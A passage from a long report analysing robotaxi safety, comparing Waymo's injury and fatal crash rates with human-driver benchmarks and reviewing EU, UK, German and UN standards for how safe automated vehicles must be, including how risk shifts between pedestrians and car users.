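| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% (74 to 94) | 14 | 34% (−25 to 70) |
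| Motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% (63 to 92) | 14 | 42% (−15 to 75) |

This test is deliberately harsh on Waymo, because the IIHS rates are regional averages with no correction for unreported crashes, and central San Francisco has more cyclists than the suburbs of Phoenix. The result for pedestrians still holds under this test, but the results for cyclists and motorcyclists depend on Waymo's benchmark being roughly right. It may well be, but an outsider has more reason to believe that the cars are safer for pedestrians than to believe that they are safer for cyclists and motorcyclists.

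### The mix of crashes

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of their rate, so it needs no mileage data and can include every operator that files federal reports. Jang used a language model to sort written crash descriptions by type, and compared 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-recorded crashes. Because the federal reports include many trivial contacts, Jang repeated the comparison under several definitions of which crashes were serious enough to count, and kept only the differences that held under all of them.

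Two types of crash made up a smaller share of self-driving cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. For crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, the share was between 23 and 46 per cent of the human figure, and for single-vehicle crashes it was between 19 and 56 per cent. The turning result is less certain because the federal data provide no direct check on how accurately the model identified those crashes.

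Other differences disappeared. When any towed vehicle made a crash count as serious, reversing crashes seemed to make up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for self-driving cars as for human drivers. But companies often tow their own cars for reasons unrelated to damage, and the difference disappeared when Jang counted only tows of the other party's vehicle.

Single-vehicle crashes can make up a smaller share of all crashes without becoming any rarer per mile. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 13 of them involving a single vehicle. If self-driving cars have 13 single-vehicle crashes and 187 of other kinds over the same distance, their single-vehicle share is half as large, but they crash twice as often. Waymo's smaller share does reflect a lower rate, since Teoh and colleagues found 85 per cent fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile. For the other operators,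 nobody can tell whether the smaller share reflects fewer single-vehicle crashes or more crashes of other kinds.

Jang also found that the automated cars rear-ended someone about 12 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended, while for human drivers the two happen equally often. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) found a similar pattern in 78 Waymo crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment. In 48 of them, the Waymo was hit from behind.

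This could mean that the cars drive well, or that they brake in ways that other drivers don't expect. When a chain of cars ran into a stopped Waymo in Denver in August 2026, two drivers told reporters that it had stopped for no reason. Waymo replied that it was yielding to a pedestrian, and police cited one of the drivers for following too closely, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026). The rate per mile is more informative than either account. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40 per cent less often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers, with an interval from 65 per cent less to 3 per cent more. So there is no sign that Waymos are rear-ended more often than human drivers, although they may still be rear-ended more often than they need to be.

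### How far the objections go

Waymo's staff wrote or co-wrote most of these studies, and even IIHS relied on the company's mileage data and crash descriptions. In 26 crashes, the coded points of contact showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle, but Jang's language model recognised this from the operators' descriptions in only seven. Jang attributes this to how operators frame events, which may mislead human readers too. Operators can also omit details, as Cruise did when it failed to report its 2023 pedestrian crash fully, which led to a consent order with NHTSA.

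However, the law requires operators to report every crash with an injury, Waymo lets anyone download its list of cases, and the main papers have passed peer review. A biased benchmark is also more plausible than falsified data, because to erase the difference in injury crashes, Waymo would need to have overstated its mileage more than fivefold or hidden more than four out of five injuries.

Some analysts object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, as Quartz (2026) reported. Comparing them with human drivers on similar roads in the same neighbourhoods deals with much of this objection. It doesn't account for weather or time of day, because the official estimates of human driving are annual averages. Waymo can suspend its service before a storm, while the human figures include people who drove through it. But 41 per cent of Waymo's police-reportable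 crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent for human drivers, which may mean that its cars do more of their driving at night, when the risk is higher. It is hard to know whether the remaining bias favours Waymo or human drivers.

Empty cars are a more concrete problem, because they have fewer people to injure. Jang estimates that this explains about 42 per cent of the difference between automated and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo replies that its cars also have 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag goes off, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. A rough calculation supports the company. By Hubbard's figures, a rider was aboard for about 52 per cent of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. If that share held for all of Waymo's driving, and every injury crash had happened with a rider aboard, the injury-crash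 rate on miles with a rider would be about 1.3 per million, still 66 per cent below Waymo's benchmark.

Waymo's cars have been in three serious-injury crashes, against an expected 58. The objection that there are too few severe crashes to judge was a good one at 7.1 million miles, but it is now much weaker for serious injuries. The count depends on police reports, and Waymo marks the severity as unknown if it can't obtain one. But even six more serious crashes would leave a reduction of 84 per cent.

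A better objection is that the count leaves out some dangers. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US Route 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. About two minutes later, a driver steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain, Understanding AI reports. Waymo's stated rules exclude this crash from its comparison both because nothing touched the Waymo and because the crash happened on a freeway. Crash statistics also rarely capture a blocked ambulance, as The Verge Today points out, or a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

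One such crash hardly changes a comparison of 183 with 1,024. But it shows that the rules leave out a kind of harm that a cautious, easily stranded car may be especially likely to contribute to. Counting all crashes near stationary robotaxis, including those in which nobody hit the robotaxi, would help establish how common this is.

### Other operators

Tesla, Zoox and Avride, another robotaxi developer, do not publish the driverless mileage needed for such a comparison. Tesla claims 10 million autonomous miles, but it is unclear how many had a supervisor. Even if none did, human drivers would cause only about two serious-injury crashes over that distance at the human crash rate Waymo uses as its benchmark, so having no such crashes would be weak evidence of safety. Baidu operates mainly in China, outside the US reporting system, and its total of 20 million rides does not show how safe its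 cars are without a count of crashes and miles.

Between July 2021 and the end of 2024, Teoh and colleagues found 89 police-reportable crashes for Waymo, 50 for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, including those with a supervisor on board. These raw counts reflect how much each company drove more than how well. All the driverless crashes involved Waymo or Cruise vehicles, so the study provides almost no evidence of how a Zoox or a Tesla performs without a supervisor.

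Analysts can also leave out whole companies by accident. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car in its reports, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that selecting only the reports marked "none" gives 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company.

Waymo's crash rate reflects one company's sensors, software, maps and remote staff, on streets that the company chose, so a good record for Waymo is not evidence about other companies' cars. Cruise and Waymo both ran driverless cars in San Francisco in 2023. Cruise withdrew its fleet that October, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, while Waymo went on to expand. Waymo's results show that a driverless car can have a much lower injury rate than human drivers, but each competitor still has to show this for its own car.

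### Deaths

At least three fatal crashes had involved driverless Waymos by the end of August 2026, and in none of them was the Waymo the apparent cause. The first was in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. A speeding SUV hit a line of cars at a red light, one of which was an empty Waymo, and killed a person and a dog, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. In another crash, a human driver ran into an empty Waymo as it slowed to turn into a car park. In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, as CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) described. (The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a supervisor at the wheel.)

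Human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over the 222 billion miles in the IIHS study, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national death rates quoted earlier, partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each of them. At the study's rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars were in three, but cars exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would be in three or fewer about 15 per cent of the time. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a separate result on deaths.

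Waymo compares better with human drivers when we count only the deaths each driver caused, because it has apparently caused none. That also lowers the human figure. If human drivers were mainly to blame in half of their fatal crashes, they would have caused about three over the same distance. A driver just as safe would have a 5 per cent chance of causing none, which is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the figure of half is an assumption, and judgements of blame rest partly on Waymo's own account.

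Waymo also cites simulations of fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. When its software replaced the driver who initiated the crash, it avoided every crash. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82 per cent. This is good evidence that the car would not repeat common human mistakes. The simulations can't reveal a fatal mistake that only a machine would make, because they include only crashes that humans had.

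If Waymo's true rate of fatal crashes is half the human rate, its cars would need to drive nearly 900 million miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that their rate is lower. At the pace of spring 2026, they would reach that distance around the middle of 2029, or sooner if the fleet grows. Until then, the case that Waymo's cars reduce deaths rests mainly on their serious-injury record and on the assumption that they are not prone to some rare kind of fatal crash that has yet to occur.

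## How low the risk must be

People who agree on a fleet's death rate can still disagree about whether it is low enough. If a fleet of self-driving cars covered a billion miles a year at roughly the current death rate for human driving in the US, about 12 people a year would die in its crashes. (That rate is 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, between the rates for 2013 and 2022 quoted earlier.) At half the human rate the figure would be 6, and at a fifth it would be 2.4. Safety engineers, ethicists and legislators have proposed several standards for judging such a fleet, and which of these three versions should be on the road depends on the standard used.

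### Six standards for one fleet

The strictest-sounding standard is that the cars should cause no avoidable harm. It sets no limit on the number of deaths. A fleet with 2.4 deaths a year would fail if one of them was avoidable, and a fleet with 12 would pass if none was. Everything depends on what "avoidable" means, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) gives a partial answer for level 4 cars. If a pedestrian or another vehicle enters the car's path, the car has to avoid a collision when the time left is more than

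T = v/(2b) + r + s/2

Here v is the closing speed, b is the braking deceleration (6 metres per second squared for most cars), r is the delay before braking starts (0.1 seconds) and s is the time the brakes take to reach full force (0.3 seconds). At a closing speed of 30 km/h (19 mph), T is 0.94 seconds. The requirement applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

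This formula takes the car's speed as given, so it leaves out the earlier choice of that speed. By the calculation in the Santa Monica case, the Waymo could not stop for the girl from 17 mph but could have stopped from 15. Whether her injury was avoidable therefore depends on whether we count the car's choice of speed outside a school or only what it could do once she appeared.

British safety law uses a different standard, that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. A company has to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose that each fleet has 20,000 cars, and that a better sensor would cost $1,000 per car per year and prevent a tenth of the deaths. The sensors would cost $20 million a year per fleet, or $17 million for each death prevented in the fleet with 12 deaths a year, $33 million in the fleet with 6 and $83 million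 in the fleet with 2.4. If a regulator values preventing a death at $13 million, and treats anything over three times that as grossly disproportionate, the first two fleets need the sensor but the third does not. The third would still need a cheap software fix that saved one life every ten years.

French railways have long required a new system to be at least as safe, overall, as the comparable system already in use. The fleet with 12 deaths just passes. Because the requirement applies to overall safety, the developer can trade one danger against another, so the cars could be worse than human drivers at handling floods if they were better at handling red lights.

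Another standard from railway engineering is that a new technology should not noticeably add to a person's ordinary risk of death. The version in the European railway standard EN 50126 starts from deaths linked to technology, such as those from transport, machines and sport, and leaves out illness. The rate is lowest among children aged 5 to 15, and EN 50126 takes it to be 2 in 10,000 a year. A single technical system may add a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000. If a million people share the risk from our fleet equally, the limit is 10 deaths a year, so the fleet with 12 deaths fails. But if the fleet is spread over a region of 10 million people, the limit is 100 deaths, and a fleet eight times as deadly as human drivers would pass. Applied to a whole country, the limit is extremely strict. About 12 in 100,000 people die on US roads each year, which is 12 times the limit. Even if cars five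 times as safe replaced all human driving, deaths would still exceed it.

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. Under one of them, the authorities may license the cars only if they are expected to cause less harm than human driving, which the commission called "a positive balance of risks". The commission accepted that some risk would remain even then, but kept complete prevention of harm as the long-term aim. By this standard, the authorities would reject the fleet with 12 deaths and accept one with 11.

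That assumes that each mile in a self-driving car replaces one mile of human driving, but robotaxis drive many of their miles empty. If our fleet had the same share of empty miles as Waymo's in California, it would carry a rider for only 521 million of its billion miles. If those riders had driven themselves, about 6.3 people would have died. The fleet with 6 deaths is only slightly better than that, and a fleet 20 per cent safer per mile than human drivers would cause 3.3 more deaths than the driving it replaced. The fleet compares better if its riders would otherwise have taken ordinary taxis, which also drive around empty, and worse if they would have taken a bus.

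The last standard, the level of a careful and competent driver, leaves bad human driving out of the comparison. Its limit for our fleet is probably between 3 and 9 deaths, for reasons the next part explains.

| Standard | 12 deaths a year | 6 deaths | 2.4 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No avoidable harm | Depends on each death | Depends on each death | Depends on each death |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Fails without the sensor | Fails without the sensor | Passes without the sensor |
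| At least as safe as the existing system | Just passes | Passes | Passes |
| No noticeable addition to ordinary risk (a million people exposed) | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Positive risk balance, mile for mile | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Positive risk balance, counting empty miles | Fails | Just passes | Passes |
| Careful and competent driver | Fails | Unclear | Passes |

### Which human driver?

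The average death rate includes drivers who are drunk, tired or distracted. In the talk *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman (2024) attributed 28 per cent of US road deaths to alcohol or other impairment, 26 per cent to speeding, 9 per cent to distraction and 2 per cent to drowsiness. Excluding the deaths from impairment lowers the benchmark for our fleet from 12 to 8.6 deaths per billion miles. Excluding all four groups would lower it to 4.2 if they never overlapped, but many drunk drivers also speed. Some of these drivers would also have crashed even if sober. So a sober, attentive driver who keeps to the speed limit might be involved in about 4 to 9 deaths per billion miles.

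Risk also depends on the car. Koopman notes that the average car on US roads is about 12 years old, and many newer ones can brake automatically. The Swiss Re figures quoted earlier imply that cars from model years 2018 to 2021 had roughly 15 to 20 per cent fewer liability claims per mile than cars of all ages. If deaths were also a fifth lower, a careful driver in a modern car would be involved in about 3 to 7 deaths per billion miles. The fleet with 6 deaths per billion miles is twice as safe as the average driver, but it might be no safer than a careful driver in a modern car.

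Differences by age and place are about as large. A 60-year-old driver is about 3.5 times as safe as a 16-year-old, by Koopman's figures, and the death rate per mile in the most dangerous US state is 3.4 times the rate in the safest. If the safest state had 6 deaths per billion miles, the most dangerous would have about 20. The fleet with 12 deaths per billion miles would double the risk in the safest state and cut it by 40 per cent in the most dangerous. A developer that used the national average as its benchmark could launch in the safest state and make the roads there more dangerous.

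RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warned the UK government that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can hide such differences. The ETSC, a European road-safety group, asked the EU to base its criteria on recent accident data for the area and service concerned, and to require more safety than that data shows.

The benchmark also changes over time. The British government wants to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured on the roads by 65 per cent from its 2022–2024 level by 2035. If it succeeds and traffic stays the same, a self-driving fleet that only matched the earlier average risk would be nearly three times as dangerous as the average vehicle in 2035.

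"Careful and competent" avoids some of these problems by describing how someone drives rather than averaging over everybody, but testers need a description they can use. For automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining it as a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. At British government workshops on the subject, someone suggested the advanced driving test, and others liked the idea. Both describe skill clearly enough for an assessor to judge how the taxi should approach a crossing. But nobody publishes a death rate for drivers who meet either standard, so an assessor can't use them to decide how many deaths per billion miles would be too many.

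### What the laws compare the car with

| Legal text | The comparison | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 (level 3) | A "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle" | In force |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 (level 4) | In the 2022 text, a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations | In force, amended in March 2026 |
| German regulation on autonomous vehicles | In some clauses no danger at all, in others the ordinary risk of local traffic or the safety of human driving | In force |
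| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Careful and competent human drivers, and better road safety overall | Enacted, with the detailed principles still in draft |
| UN Regulation No. 185 (level 3 and above) | A competent and careful human driver | Awaiting the end of an objection period |

UN Regulation No. 157 requires a car to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It allows that some crashes will still happen, and that a car can prevent only some of the crashes that a competent human could not. Nolte and colleagues note that the regulation's definition of unreasonable risk does not mention the operational design domain, the conditions in which a car is designed to drive itself. A developer could therefore compare the risk from a car that drives only on quiet motorways with the risk from people who drive everywhere.

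The EU regulation's definition is different, although Nolte and colleagues quote it as if it were the same. The 2022 text compares the car with "a manually driven vehicle in comparable transportation services and situations" within its operational design domain. This closes the gap about quiet motorways, but it leaves out "competently and carefully", so a developer could read it as a comparison with ordinary drivers, including drunk ones. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the text in March 2026. Its preamble, reproduced by Europalov, mentions adapting several definitions to the UN's evolving rules.

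A footnote to the 2022 text is one of the few places where a regulator has given a number. It suggests that a developer could aim for one death in 10 million hours of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. At an average of 25 mph, our fleet would take 40 million hours to drive its billion miles, so the limit would be 4 deaths. At 15 mph, it would take 67 million hours, and the limit would be 6.7. The fleet with 6 deaths would therefore exceed the limit at 25 mph but meet it at 15 mph. The number is only indicative, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the risk is reasonable.

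In its specific tests, the EU regulation sometimes requires more than any human could do. The formula for avoidable collisions allows the automated car 0.1 seconds to start braking, while the regulation elsewhere allows approaching traffic 1.5 seconds to react. Other tests reward the wrong behaviour. If a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h (about 12 mph) before any impact. Under a literal reading, a car that had already slowed to 12 mph because it could not see behind a parked van would have to stop completely to comply, while a car doing 30 mph could comply and still hit her at 18 mph.

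The German rules mix absolute and relative standards of safety. As Nolte and colleagues translate them, one clause forbids a self-driving car to endanger life and limb, and another requires the authorities to withdraw its permit if such hazards "cannot be ruled out". No moving car could meet either requirement. A third clause forbids only significant danger beyond the general risk typical of local traffic, and the fleet with 12 deaths might satisfy it. But an annex calls for tests that can show the car is safer than human-driven vehicles, and that fleet would fail them. Officials presumably apply the relative clauses, since the absolute ones would ban every car, but a developer has no assurance that a court would do the same after a death.

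### Britain's careful and competent driver

The UK Automated Vehicles Act sets two aims. Authorised cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and road safety in Great Britain must be better with the cars than without them. A fleet that met the first aim could still miss the second if it drew most of its riders from buses.

The choice of which driver to compare the cars with followed years of argument. The Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart, which advise on law reform, had offered three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a crash through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. The commissions' report includes the heading "All three standards too low". The previous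 government then proposed the careful and competent driver, which 56 per cent of respondents to its consultation supported and 39 per cent opposed.

In June 2026 the UK government published ten draft principles for applying the Act. Its consultation document, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes holding the cars to the level of careful and competent drivers rather than a higher one. The government argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that adding to the international rules would delay the cars and their benefits. Its press release, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), called the careful and competent standard a higher bar than the average human driver. Under the tenth principle, any comparison with human drivers must use people who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, in comparable places and circumstances, which would rule out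 the benchmark of 12 deaths.

Some people asked for a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The government declined because British trials will be too small to give statistically significant results for some years, police records are unreliable in some areas, and collision figures arrive only after the cars are on the road. These are good reasons for not requiring a number before release, but they are weaker for the annual review that the Act also requires, because a minister who reports that the cars have made roads safer will need to estimate how safe the roads are with and without them.

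The principles instead describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The government expects that cars which behave like careful and competent drivers will, collectively, be as safe as those drivers. This expectation is the weakest part of the argument. An examiner who sees a learner stop for a pedestrian in a grey coat can reasonably assume that the learner would also stop for one in a yellow raincoat, but cannot assume the same of a neural network. A car might pass every test of behaviour and still have a rare failure that no human driver has, so the behavioural test is not enough without the hazard analysis and safety case.

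The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put the final principles to Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the trade body for British insurance brokers. The principles remain a draft until Parliament approves them.

### The new global rules

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a UN regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members, Japan and South Korea, and those countries recognise one another's approvals. A global technical regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the US, China and Canada, and each country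 decides whether to adopt it.

UN Regulation No. 185, the binding version, was not yet in force in late 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027. The template, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, has no legal force in Canada until the government adopts it through domestic rules, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

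Both versions require a car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and the manufacturer must show this through a safety case. Neither sets a single pass mark, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the driver as a "general concept". Manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply it, and assessors would not assume that any one approach is better. One company could therefore simulate an ideal driver's reactions while another used a list of good behaviours.

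The flexibility is understandable, because there is little agreement about who counts as a competent and careful driver. But if the estimates above are roughly right, two companies could choose benchmarks of 3 and 9 deaths per billion miles and both claim to match such a driver. National authorities will have to decide which claims to accept, and because they recognise one another's approvals, a manufacturer has a reason to apply to the most lenient authority.

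### A good average does not excuse a bad habit

The US has no federal safety standard specifically for automated driving. NHTSA can still act against a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, and it looks for particular faults instead of comparing the total harm a fleet causes with the harm human drivers cause. Koopman's examples of faults that lead to recalls include rolling through stop signs, braking for no reason and a faulty display. Waymo issued the recalls described earlier despite its low injury rate.

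Comparing averages would miss most of these faults. Suppose that the fleet with 2.4 deaths a year also drives past stopped school buses, and that this will kill one child every ten years. The expected number of deaths a year rises from 2.4 to 2.5, and the improvement on human drivers falls from 80 per cent to 79. That change is too small to detect by counting crashes, but anyone who watched a video of a car passing a stopped school bus could see the problem. New software could correct the fault in every car, so it makes little sense to tolerate it just because the cars do well at junctions. Koopman makes the same point about people, who are not allowed to run red lights just because they otherwise drive safely.

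Looking for defects only catches faults that somebody has noticed and can describe. A fleet that was slightly worse than human drivers at everything, with no fault that stood out, might never face a recall. The two methods are useful together because a total shows whether the cars as a whole are too dangerous, and a defect investigation shows what to fix.

### What people say they will accept

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr asked how much risk a society will accept in return for the benefits of a technology, a question that later researchers shortened to "How safe is safe enough?" To answer this, he compared the death rates of activities that people already tolerated with the benefits they received. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from things they choose, such as skiing, as from things others impose on them, such as a power station.

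If we applied that ratio to self-driving cars, pedestrians would be entitled to almost complete safety. But pedestrians already live with a large risk from human drivers, and they did not choose it. Starr's method counts putting up with a risk as accepting it, and a person who has to cross a road to reach work has hardly accepted the risk of being hit. The ratio is better evidence that control and choice matter to people than it is of where to set a limit.

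Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people directly whether they accepted different levels of traffic risk, in scenarios with either self-driving cars or human drivers. To be as tolerable as human driving, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe. Half of the respondents hoped for traffic risk to be about a hundred times lower than it is now. For our fleet, the first level of safety would mean 2.4 to 3 deaths a year, and the second would mean one death about every eight years.

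In three studies with 4,566 people, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021, *How safe is safe enough?*) traced these high demands partly to distrust of algorithms and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. If "average" means the middle driver, no more than half of drivers can be better than average. The belief is more reasonable if "average" means the overall death rate, because a minority of drunk and reckless drivers push that rate up, so most drivers can be safer than it.

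Answers like these depend on how researchers present the numbers, and few people have a feel for the difference between 2 and 12 deaths in a billion miles. The answers are therefore better evidence that people want a higher safety standard than of how much higher it should be. The six British workshops also suggest that people want a higher standard. Support for using the careful and competent driver as the standard was moderate, and it rose when participants understood that this meant someone better than average. The government also cites a survey report from the consultancy DG Cities, which found that a standard above that level could significantly increase support.

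People's willingness to ride in a driverless car is not a direct measure of the risk they think acceptable. UC San Diego's *Americans Don't Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash* describes an analysis of 4,631 US adults, more than 62 per cent of whom would probably or definitely not want to ride in one. About 85 per cent expected the cars to put drivers out of work, which a person can object to however safe the cars are. The data also come from November 2021, before most Americans had any chance to ride in a driverless car.

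Research in 2024 found that knowing more about self-driving cars lowered perceived risk only through trust. Among people who trusted the cars equally, those who knew more did not see less risk. We would expect this if people have to rely mostly on the company's word. Companies often assume that people will worry less once they know more, but this pattern does not show that a publicity campaign would raise trust, since people who already trust the cars may read more about them.

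### Is parity enough?

Suppose a developer can offer a fleet with 9.6 deaths a year, 20 per cent below the human average. If it replaces average human driving mile for mile, keeping it off the road results in 2.4 more deaths a year. Anyone who insists on a fleet five times as safe has to justify those deaths, and the victims of human drivers did not agree to be hit either. This is a strong argument against demanding a hundredfold improvement before any car can operate. How many deaths a delay would cause depends on how quickly the cars improve with use, which is much less certain.

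The usual reply is that people are entitled to more protection from a risk that others impose and they cannot control. This is partly right for passengers. A sober driver in a modern car, with a benchmark of 3 to 7 deaths per billion miles, would take a bigger risk by switching to the fleet with 9.6. She would give up the control that made her safer than average. But she can decline to ride, if the company tells her the figures.

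A pedestrian at a crossing cannot opt out of the risk from either self-driving cars or human drivers. If a self-driving fleet is 20 per cent less likely to hit her than the average driver it replaces, it reduces a risk that was already imposed on her. So imposing a risk is not by itself a reason to hold self-driving cars to a stricter standard than human drivers. Society sometimes pays more to reduce risks that people cannot control. By one estimate, British train operators have been willing to spend tens of millions of pounds for each life saved, far more than anyone spends on the roads. This may reassure rail passengers, but spending the same money on safer road junctions would probably save more people.

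A better reason for strictness is that a developer can do more about its risk than a legislature can do about tired or drunk drivers, because the developer can correct a fault in its whole fleet. If it knows about a fault and leaves it in place, the fleet's good average safety record doesn't excuse that. The standard also affects what the developer builds. If a fleet with 11 deaths a year can get a licence, the developer has less reason to pay for a sensor that would reduce deaths to 10.

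This favours setting the minimum at the level of a careful driver rather than an average one, combined with a continuing duty to remove dangers when the cost is reasonable. The higher minimum could delay deployment while developers work to reach it. Waymo's record suggests that at least one company can already meet it for injuries in the cities where it operates. No company has yet driven enough miles to show the same for deaths.

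## How risk is divided among people on the road

A risk transfer is a change that lowers risk for some people on the road and raises it for others, and it can happen even when total deaths fall. Koopman and Widen imagine an automated driving system that halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. Suppose that 100 people a year die on a city's roads, 20 of them pedestrians. With the new system, 50 people a year die, 40 of them pedestrians, so deaths among everyone else fall from 80 to 10.

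### When deaths halve but pedestrian deaths double

If only total harm matters, the new cars are a great success, and anyone who wants to ban them has to justify 50 more deaths a year. But the cars fail if no group may end up worse off, because 20 more pedestrians die.

A third approach is to look at whoever is worst off before and after, but the answer depends on how we define the groups. Most people walk and ride in cars on the same day, so "pedestrians" and "car users" are largely the same people. The transfer matters most for those who only walk. Suppose that the city has a million people, that a fifth of them never travel by car and walk four times as much as the others, and that everyone else who dies is in a car.

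| Deaths per million people a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People who never travel by car | 50 | 100 |
| People who travel by car | 113 | 38 |

Before the new cars are introduced, car users are the worst-off group, at 113 deaths per million. Afterwards, the worst-off group is people without cars, at 100. Because the highest risk falls slightly, the new cars would be acceptable under a rule based only on the risk to the worst-off group, even though they double the risk for people who never use one. They would be unacceptable under the same rule if those people walked more than five times as much as the others. They would also be unacceptable if we measured risk per mile and walking was already the more dangerous way to travel, because the new cars make walking more dangerous.

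The clearer objections to the new cars concern consent and benefit. Car users chose to ride, and they get the trip and the extra safety. People who never ride get twice the risk and little in return. The old traffic was also unfair to them, since human drivers killed 20 pedestrians a year without anyone's consent, but that is a poor reason to raise the number to 40.

The example is hard partly because it offers only two options. A developer could also make the cars slow down more around pedestrians, at some added risk to the people inside. Suppose this brought pedestrian deaths back to 20 and raised other deaths from 10 to 35. The total would be 55, five more than with the faster cars but 45 fewer than with human drivers, and no group would be worse off than before. This option is easier to defend, though it would be less so if protecting the pedestrians led to 40 more deaths overall instead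 of five.

Nothing like this has happened so far. Waymo's cars have injured fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do. But the example shows that a single total can hide how risk is divided among people on the road.

### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen would deal with such cases by redefining a car as acceptably safe if its safety case shows that it meets every safety constraint. A safety constraint is any limit that the people affected place on the car's risk or on some other aspect of it. One constraint would normally cap total risk. Others might cap the risk to any individual, or limit patterns of harm such as a rise in deaths among emergency crews at the roadside. In the example, the developer would minimise total deaths while keeping pedestrian deaths to 20 or fewer, a limit that the slower cars would meet and the faster ones would not.

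Koopman and Widen also broaden the definition of risk to cover patterns of losses as well as single events, each weighted by its importance to the people affected. A loss can be damage to society as well as an injury, and it counts regardless of who was to blame. Some of these losses are too indirect for a vehicle engineer to calculate, so they suggest addressing them with rules for how the vehicle behaves. For example, a rule could require a robotaxi to leave the traffic lanes whenever a fire engine with its lights on is nearby, even if its software detects no danger of a collision. Another rule could require it to avoid a street where another robotaxi has just got stuck.

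It is hard to decide which groups should get a constraint. Koopman advises developers to avoid raising any group's risk and to make an extra effort for vulnerable ones. No developer can do this for literally every group, because dividing people finely enough will always reveal some who are worse off. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a fleet leaves the risk unchanged for 20 groups and an analyst tests each at the usual 5 per cent level, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will appear to have changed. The constraints therefore need to cover a few groups named in advance, such as pedestrians, children, wheelchair users and emergency crews. Even then, crashes may be too rare to show whether a fleet meets the constraints, as the uncertain figures for cyclists showed.

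Nolte and colleagues, in their review of safety definitions, agree that safety involves more than a count of injuries, but think the new definitions are partly misguided. They point out that older definitions of risk are already broad enough, since the most general one is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and an objective can be anything. They also object that "loss" describes the effects of a harm rather than the harm itself. They would instead define harm as a violation of what people value, including physical wellbeing, mobility and respect for the law. People rank these values differently, and developers would have to balance them and record their reasons.

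The criticism is fair about the vocabulary, but the two approaches can give different results. If a developer balances values against each other, a large enough gain for car users can outweigh 20 more pedestrian deaths. A constraint rules that out, however large the gain. Balancing suits a conflict between a pedestrian's safety and a passenger's time, where some trade-off is unavoidable. When making one group safer means more deaths in another, a fixed limit protects people who have no say in the developer's decision.

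### How driving choices shift risk

A car that brakes for every unclear shape near the kerb protects pedestrians, but the driver behind may run into it. Koopman and Widen list this "phantom" braking among the ways a cautious car can endanger others. So far there is no sign that it has made Waymo's cars more likely to be rear-ended than cars driven by humans. If anything, other drivers rear-end them less often per mile. Shifting some risk from pedestrians to the driver behind would also be reasonable, because that driver is protected by a seat belt and the car's metal body, and can keep a longer gap.

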